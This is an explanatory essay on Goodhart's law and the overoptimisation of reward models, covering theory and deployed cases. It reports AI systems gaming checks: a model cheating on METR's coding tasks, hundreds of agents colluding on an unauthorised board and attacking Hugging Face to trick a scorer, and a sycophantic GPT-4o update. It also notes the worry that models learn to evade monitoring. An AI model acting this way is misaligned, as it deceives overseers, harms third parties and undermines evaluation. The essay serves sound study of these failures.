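Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b the losses that later overtake them. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If the curve continued, all the gains would be gone at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so somebody who watched only the proxy would not know that the gold score was falling.

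Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, so there is no theory behind them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which makes it less likely that the formula fits by accident.

Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise sooner than one with 1.2 billion, as the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A penalty on KL divergence didn't help much, as it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh judgements k times during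 optimisation should add b·d·log k to the final gain if the constants stayed the same, but they didn't run that experiment.

Language models trained directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, can also get better and then worse as optimisation continues. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found this pattern when they tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. When they let a model move far from its starting point, it was often at its best after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model was less prone to this, and with one of the three methods it showed little or no decline.

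These experiments measure the gap between two machine-made scores. Gao and colleagues judged results with a gold reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts. Real overoptimisation also includes the gap between those judgements and what people want, so the peak, measured by what people want, could come earlier than the experiments suggest.

### What more data buys

If a proxy breaks under pressure, an obvious response is to collect more human judgements and train a better one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much that helps. Write C for the number of comparisons between pairs of answers in the training data, and K for the *KL budget*, the most KL divergence that engineers allow. In their model, where the true rewards of answers have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most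 about

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pC)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The formula follows from the fact that the best of n draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. A budget of K nats allows a search over about e^K answers, so the best of them is about √(2K) standard deviations above average. But C comparisons involve at most 2C different answers, and nothing in the data distinguishes the rest from average, so the data also limit the achievable gain, however large the search.

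Suppose engineers have 10,000 comparisons and a budget of 5 nats, and take p as 1. The logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the budget is what limits them and more data would add nothing. If they raise the budget beyond 9.2, the data become the limit, and pushing further risks overoptimisation. Now let them collect 100 million comparisons. The logarithm doubles to 18.4, and its square root rises by a factor of about 1.4. Ten thousand times as much human judgement has raised the ceiling by about 40%, and they would have to double the KL budget to use it. (If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the factor is about 1.7.)

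Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to judge between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the results. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √log C explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √C and 57% for one proportional to C. A curve in log C explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit very slightly better than √log C. √log C had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. These results are good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain.

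The researchers haven't yet tested the law on human preferences or on models trained by reinforcement learning. If it holds there, collecting more judgements of the same kind is a slow way to make a proxy withstand more optimisation. A different kind of evidence about G might work better.

### Why a KL budget can fail

Engineers limit KL divergence to try to keep a model close to the kind of answers that its reward model scores reliably. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail.

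The problem is that a model can raise its average reward a lot by changing its behaviour very rarely. Suppose that the chance of the starting model producing an answer with a reward above x is 1/x³. Now change the model so that one answer in 100 has a reward above 1,000, and leave the others as they were. The average reward rises by more than 10, while the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 has a reward above a million, the average again rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Changes of this kind can make the average reward arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. If the rewards instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

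If those enormous rewards are errors, the model is almost exactly as useful as it was at the start, since it behaves the same way 99,999 times out of 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the result, because the model only fails to improve. They also prove only that such models exist. They don't show that training would produce one, though they think this is more likely with a fixed cap on KL divergence than with an ordinary penalty. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, they prove that relaxing the penalty makes the model as useful as you like.

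The method of optimisation matters too. If the starting model gives an answer once in 10^18 attempts, that answer will almost never appear among 1,000 samples, so best-of-n can't exploit it as a retrained model could. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) makes this precise for a family of heavy tails that are thinner than power laws. For these, the reward best-of-n can reach grows only as a power of log n, and the severe form of the failure doesn't occur.

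Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03 points. So the shortcut that heavy tails would allow didn't seem to be available.

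This is decent evidence about two small models. A light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't guarantee them, and nobody can search every possible string. Gao and colleagues also saw the true score fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true value, so that whatever earns an undeserved reward also tends to make an answer worse. That fits the padded answers Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments. If the errors do depend on true value, checking the tail isn't enough to show that a proxy is safe to optimise.

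### Is harmful overoptimisation the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a strong Goodhart effect is plausible for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down everything people want as a formula, and training never satisfies even the written objective perfectly, so there is always a discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. This discrepancy can grow in the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Avoiding a strong Goodhart effect requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely for something as complicated as human preferences. Because the goal has no formula, nobody can work out the discrepancy's tail or locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting model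 size.

The weak step in the argument is from "there is always a discrepancy" to "its tail is probably thick". An inevitable discrepancy may still be small and well behaved, and not knowing the tail's shape is no evidence that it is thick. The theorems the argument relies on cover particular families of distributions, as its proponents acknowledge. Kwa and colleagues' tests of reward models suggest a thin tail instead.

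Engineers can't observe ξ, but they can learn something about the tail by sampling M as often as they like. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses how the tail of the proxy score changes the effects of selection. If extreme scores are very rare, some kinds of trouble are less likely.

But it doesn't count against all of them, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a point that supports Maier and colleagues. Suppose a test gives every system a score between 0 and 100, and a few of the systems would do immense damage once in use. M has no extreme values, but ξ is M minus G, so ξ is hugely positive where G is hugely negative, and the discrepancy has a heavy tail because the harm does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this speculative, since G and ξ are then unlikely to be independent. Still, it seems a better reason than the complexity of human preferences to worry about powerful systems, and it applies much more to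 a system that runs a power grid than to one that summarises Reddit posts.

The case for a limit doesn't depend on thick tails. Gao and colleagues found a peak in models whose tails may well have been thin. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion theoretically. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Yet even a proxy with little information can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. They call this "Goldilocks' law". It is a reason to limit optimisation but not to abandon it, since stopping far too early forgoes benefits.

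In the laboratory, researchers can sometimes predict when to stop optimising a proxy. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a reward model of a given size, and Aouad and colleagues suggest setting K at about log(pC), though both groups had a gold score to check against. Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the stopping point in advance is therefore too strong for the laboratory. Outside it, people have to keep checking whether results are still improving, and what they find can be hard to interpret. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that progress can stall because the proxy gives a bad answer a middling reward and the model lingers near that answer on its way to better ones, so it would be a mistake to stop during such a stall.

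Surveys work fairly well as a check when the effects of optimisation show up quickly. The owner of a recommender can survey users every month and undo the latest change if they are less happy. If a school system's proxy does its damage over ten years, the surveys will look fine for most of that time, and people will have to choose a limit on optimisation without knowing whether they have already passed the point where more of it does harm.

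## What happens when automated systems optimise measures in practice

Gao and colleagues could see a proxy fail because they had built a gold score to compare it with. The companies that train and sell AI systems have no gold score for what people want, so people have to detect a proxy's failure from other evidence, such as a record of what the model did, a tester's unease, or the medical histories of patients whom a program ranked too low. The known cases are a biased sample because they exclude failures that left no such evidence.

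### A test that a model can pass without doing the work

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR wants to know how much software work the model can do (G), but it records whether the model's answers pass each task's checks (M).

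GPT-5.6 Sol often passed in ways that the tasks didn't allow. In one case it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR counts it as cheating when a model does better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The estimate then depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

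| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving two honestly, failing two and cheating on six. Its success rate is 20% if the testers count the cheats as failures, 80% if they count them as successes, and 50% if they discard them, which leaves only four attempts. The right answer depends on what the model would have done on those six tasks if it had not cheated, which nobody observed. Counting cheats as failures understates the ability of a model that could have done the work honestly. Discarding them is fair only if the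 model cheats about as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Running more tasks would reduce ordinary noise, but it won't fix this problem if the model cheats on those tasks too. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three rows, so even the lowest estimate depends on how well METR detected cheating. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often models cheat. If so, the time horizon partly reflects the instructions. Cheating also makes it harder to compare models. The standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, but that ranking assumes that we can't infer anything about a model's ability from its cheating.

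METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible fallback but a weak one, because other benchmarks may have the same problem and an evaluation is supposed to find out whether the trend still holds. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on its private information, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions.

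In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure, because the model passed without using the ability the test is meant to detect. METR noticed this during the evaluation but could not recover a reliable number afterwards. The direct damage was to one measurement of one product, but the failure also made time horizons less reliable as a measure of how fast AI is improving, which people use them to judge.

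METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected misbehaviour is itself a proxy, so a developer that simply trained a model to lower that rate would learn little about whether the model had improved.

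### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

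OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, so those agents had no honest way to score. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was right. This belief led them to work on deceiving the check instead of returning to the intended method as a designer might have hoped. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

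This was the crudest form of causal failure, because the agents were looking for a way to set the metric directly. It was also adversarial, because hundreds of them were working against the people who had designed the test. Both labels apply even if the agents were only trying to get a passing score.

The message board started on 8 July, and most of its active users joined the attack on 11 July. Activity then dropped, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer. The drop therefore isn't evidence that anyone had fixed the proxy, and the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's remedies. A badly specified test at one company led to a break-in at another, so the harm went beyond a single product. But the conditions were unusual, because the tasks couldn't be done and the agents had been set to look for security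 holes. The case shows how far agents can go to optimise a score when they can't do so legitimately, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that reached users in April 2025 and made the model noticeably too agreeable. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

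OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment is that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

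Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations measured agreeableness. In A/B tests, where a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests and launched the update.

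The A/B test was a poor check because it measured what the training had rewarded, which was whether answers pleased people at the time. An over-agreeable model will do well on both. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as it should. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

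The failure was mainly causal, because agreeing with people raises their approval without improving the advice. It may also have been partly extremal, since a modest weight on user feedback might have been harmless, and the trouble appeared only when several changes pushed in the same direction.

OpenAI fixed this problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to test for excessive agreeableness and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

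OpenAI published no figures on how much more agreeable the model had become or how many people it had harmed, so the main evidence is the company's own description. On that evidence, the case is a good example of successful repair, but it had unusual advantages. The change was sudden, so users could compare the new version with the one they had used a week earlier. They would have had no such contrast if the model had become a little more agreeable every month for three years. One company also controlled the model and still had the old version.

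### Training models to win customers and votes

Sellers and political campaigns have a reason to train models on whatever persuades people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each task, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for a real product, a campaign statement for a real candidate or a social media post about a real news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, then said which version they preferred and why.

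El and Zou trained each model in two ways. One simply made the majority's favourite more likely. The other, which they call text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and stories. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception and other harms. These are some of the results:

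| Model, task and training | Share of contests won | Harm | Messages with the harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales, choices only | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Llama, sales, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales, choices only | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Llama, elections, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
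| Qwen, social media, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, social media, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Populist rhetoric was much more common than deception to begin with, and it rose from 27% to 30% in Qwen's campaign statements. In one sales example, the untrained model's output did not include the material of a watch case. After text feedback, the output described the case as silicone, which was not in the product description.

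The headline figures in El and Zou's summary need careful reading. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but no real sales took place. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests instead of half. The 14% comes from a different training run, which won 55.9%. In the run that won 56.3%, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The summary's election figures also come from different runs. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media does come from the same run as the gain in engagement, but it started from a low level.

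Not every row shows a bargain in which a seller gains customers by being dishonest. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, with almost no gain in sales success. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. A cautious reading is that training on approval often makes a model less truthful, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and dishonesty and approval don't always rise together.

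El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training on text feedback. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the result with simulated customers, so the persuasion seems to carry over. The simulation left out what happens after a sale. A real customer may notice that the case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review, and a regulator may fine the seller. A model trained on sales minus returns might learn to be more honest.

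The failure is causal, because a false claim about silicone attracts buyers without improving the case. Whether it counts as a failure depends on whose goal G is. If the seller only wants sales, winning more contests is almost the same as achieving the goal, so the measure still works for the seller while the buyer bears the loss. OpenAI had a reason to withdraw a model that its users disliked, but a seller whose misleading pitches work has little reason to change them until customers, competitors or courts provide one. El and Zou studied models in a laboratory, so they show that this pressure can exist, but not that it has damaged any market.

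### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The best-known case from a deployed system is older and involves no language model. Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, and use software to decide who gets a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used product at a large hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care (G), but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year (M).

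Sicker people generally cost more, but cost also depends on whether they get treated. Suppose one patient sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while another who is equally ill can't easily get to a clinic and costs $6,000. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient higher. Black patients in the study cost less on average than equally ill white patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Without this gap, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

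This case is closest to regressional failure, because the hospital chose the top scorers on an imperfect measure and so favoured patients whose scores overstated their need. But the error was systematic, so scoring the same patients again would have produced much the same result. Goodhart's law may not apply at all, because nobody had gamed the measure and cost was a biased guide to need before any hospital used it to choose patients. The case is better evidence that organisations adopt convenient proxies without checking them than that optimisation makes good ones unreliable.

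The flaw lasted for years, as the patient records date from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in 2019. Checking the software's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. To find it, researchers needed both the scores and separate information about patients' health. Once they had found the cause, a repair was fairly easy to design. Working with the manufacturer, they tried a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

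The harm extended well beyond one hospital, because the same kind of software ranked patients across the country. But it came from one type of product, and once people knew what the software was doing, they could still remove most of the harm by changing what it predicted.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies have a harder problem, because people disagree about what a good feed would be. Twitter, now called X, ranked posts in 2023 by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Engagement serves as a proxy for what users want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how good a proxy it is in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown to each of 806 American users,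 along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet.

The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the recent tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference relative to how much tweets usually vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24), and users felt somewhat worse about that side after reading them (by 0.17). When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's choices scored very slightly higher than the recent tweets overall (by 0.06) but lower on political tweets (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore roughly as good a proxy for what users wanted as recency, and failed mainly on politics.

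*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a separate study, also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets, so the finding is less likely to be an accident of one sample. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people don't usually read tweets by answering a survey about twenty of them.

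The gap may arise because people also engage with things they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against those values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a very slight match instead.

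Users generally liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and those that Democrats replied to leaned slightly against their values. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If someone replies to a post to argue with it, the algorithm may treat the reply as interest and show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues say nobody has yet tested this mechanism causally. Their own evidence about it is also thin, because they recorded only 961 usable acts of engagement and only a small fraction were replies.

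If the explanation is right, this is a causal failure, in which the platform raises the number of replies without giving people more of what they want. It is also partly adversarial, because users can learn what the algorithm rewards and post more of it.

Asking users what they want is an obvious fix, but a better proxy for the user's goal isn't necessarily a better proxy for the public's. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted to see, and the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. This was mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Many users may want exactly that, but it may still be a bad feed for a society that needs people to get along.

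This failure has been easy to notice, but platforms have not fully fixed it. Many platforms already use surveys in their rankings to some extent, according to Milli and colleagues, but engagement still dominates because it is far more plentiful than survey answers and because advertising revenue depends on keeping people on the platform. Epstein and colleagues collected feeds in September and October 2024, about nineteen months after the earlier audit, and still found a gap between what people valued and what X promoted.

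### Whether engagement ranking has changed society

A feed that shows angry posts fails its users in a small way, but it is an example of institutional drift only if it also changes people or politics. In the best-known test of this, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the switch did not measurably change polarisation or political attitudes over the study period, which lasted up to three months.

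This is strong evidence against the simple view that ranked feeds make people hostile and that switching them off calms people down. The chronological feed also contained more untrustworthy material, so ranking by engagement isn't worse in every respect.

Switching off a ranked feed might have no effect if it has already changed whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the ranking on and off with 4,965 American users over about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some current issues. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the other way didn't change measurably. The ranked feed had led users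 to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off.

So the 2020 experiment could have missed lasting effects on political opinions. This is a weaker objection to the finding on polarisation, because Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between the parties in either direction. The conservative shift shows that a ranking can change opinions in ways that engagement figures don't record, though such a shift is not in itself a failure of the proxy. Only about a quarter of users started on the chronological feed, and they may have been unusually responsive to the change.

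Changing the content directly does seem to affect hostility, though not by much. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers re-ranked some users' feeds for a week and left the others unchanged. Moving posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content further down warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and adding more of these posts cooled them by about 2.5 points. The researchers calculated that these effects match three or more years of the long-term change in the United States. That comparison is a little generous, since nobody knows whether the effect of one week would last, and the effects on anger and sadness had already gone by the final survey.

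Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted. If this holds in larger studies, platforms could reduce hostility without losing much of the engagement they are paid for, and their commercial incentives would be a smaller obstacle to doing so than critics suppose. In the same study, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but both got more than other posts. Ranking by engagement may therefore promote hostility mostly because it promotes politics.

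These experiments cannot show whether ranking has changed society as a whole, because they assign individuals to different feeds while everyone still lives in the same political environment. Suppose years of engagement ranking had led politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, which had made everyone 5 points more hostile, whichever feed they used. An experiment would find no difference between its groups, and researchers would correctly report that changing an individual's feed had no effect. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 study. But the same gap in the evidence prevents anyone from concluding that the harm exists, and many other things made American politics more hostile over the same years. To find out, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities, including the people who write the posts, and wait long enough for the writers to adapt.

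## How people repair proxies, and what repair requires

People usually get some chance to repair a failing proxy. Repair is a cycle in which someone notices that the measure no longer tracks the goal, works out why, changes the proxy or restricts its use, and checks whether the change helped. OpenAI completed this cycle in days when ChatGPT became too agreeable. People took years to notice the problem with the hospital software, although designing a fix was then fairly easy. Researchers have pointed out the gap between measure and goal in X's feed more than once, but the company earns money from the engagement it ranks by.

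In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This takes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and any part of it can fail. In the reading example, the city might test children thoroughly only once every three years and so get its information late. The council might fail to agree on what went wrong, or it might change the test just after its schools have signed new contracts. Chin and colleagues add that the loop needs enough capacity for the problems it meets. An inspector with 500 schools may fix the problem at one while the other 499 carry on as before.

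### If nobody updates the proxy

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a simple model to work out when a proxy needs repair. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world in small steps to raise the proxy as high as possible. The machine measures everything perfectly and nobody cheats, so the proxy's only flaw is incompleteness.

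Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Suppose also that none of the four can fall below zero. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

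The table shows one path from (1, 1, 7, 7). It is only an example, because the model doesn't specify the machine's route.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility climbs to 20 and then falls below its starting value. The process is most wasteful at the end, when the proxy gains its last 0.14 points and utility falls by nearly 2.

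Because no attribute can go below zero, utility stops falling at 14.1. A platform that started at (0, 0, 10, 0), with a utility of 10, would even be better off at the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about cases where the loss can be much larger. Pick any level of utility, however low. If the machine optimises a fixed, incomplete proxy all the way, utility will end up at or below that level when two conditions hold:

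- For every level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough. How far is enough depends on the level you picked.

The theorem covers every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, whatever search method the machine uses. The boundedness condition is also necessary, because without it a machine could maximise some incomplete proxy without utility settling at or below the chosen level. Diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy the condition. For example, it holds if the values and costs of the attributes are additive, costs keep rising at some minimum rate, and the benefit of putting more resources into any one attribute shrinks towards zero.

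The theorem is a weaker prediction about companies or governments than it may sound. It describes optimisation that continues to its limit, and it doesn't establish how long the optimisation stays beneficial. It also assumes that nobody changes the proxy in the meantime.

### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person can keep gaining by updating the proxy regularly, even if it never covers everything. They call an attribute *sensitive* if spending a little more of the limited resource on it would add a lot of utility. In the example, raising an attribute slightly from 1 uses a seventh as much of the budget of 100 as raising one slightly from 7. At the start, revenue and engagement quality are therefore seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so the proxy is right to cover them. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equally sensitive. Beyond that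 point diversity and well-being are more sensitive, and the proxy should cover them instead.

If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain, provided the world stays close enough to where it was when the human chose them. The human can then look again, choose again and continue. A platform that noticed the problem only at (7, 7, 1, 1) could switch its proxy to diversity and well-being, and utility could climb back from 16 to 20. (A real community that has fallen apart may not come back so neatly.)

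For the guarantee to hold, the human has to know several things:

- the current state of the world, including the attributes outside the proxy
- which attributes are most sensitive at the moment, and how much the ones in the proxy are worth relative to one another
- how fast the machine is changing things, so as to check before the ranking goes out of date

The human must also still be able to change the proxy or switch the machine off.

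The example illustrates the speed condition by showing why a faster machine needs more frequent checks. Suppose the platform has reached (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8), where utility is 19.7. If revenue and engagement quality each rise by 0.5 before the next check, utility rises to 19.9. If they each rise by 2, utility falls to 19.5, even though the proxy was the right one at the last check.

The machine also has to be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices only as much diversity as it must to raise the proxy. Otherwise it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a small gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, without this assumption, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately and gain nothing.

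Another option is to stop the machine from changing anything outside the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but no gain may be possible. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, and the other 2 are already split in the best way between revenue and engagement quality. Combining the two approaches works better. The human picks the most and least sensitive attributes, the machine trades one off against the other while holding the rest fixed, and the human picks again. Trading revenue against diversity leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18, and trading engagement quality against well-being then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges on the best achievable outcome, though they acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine leave a large and partly unknown set of things alone.

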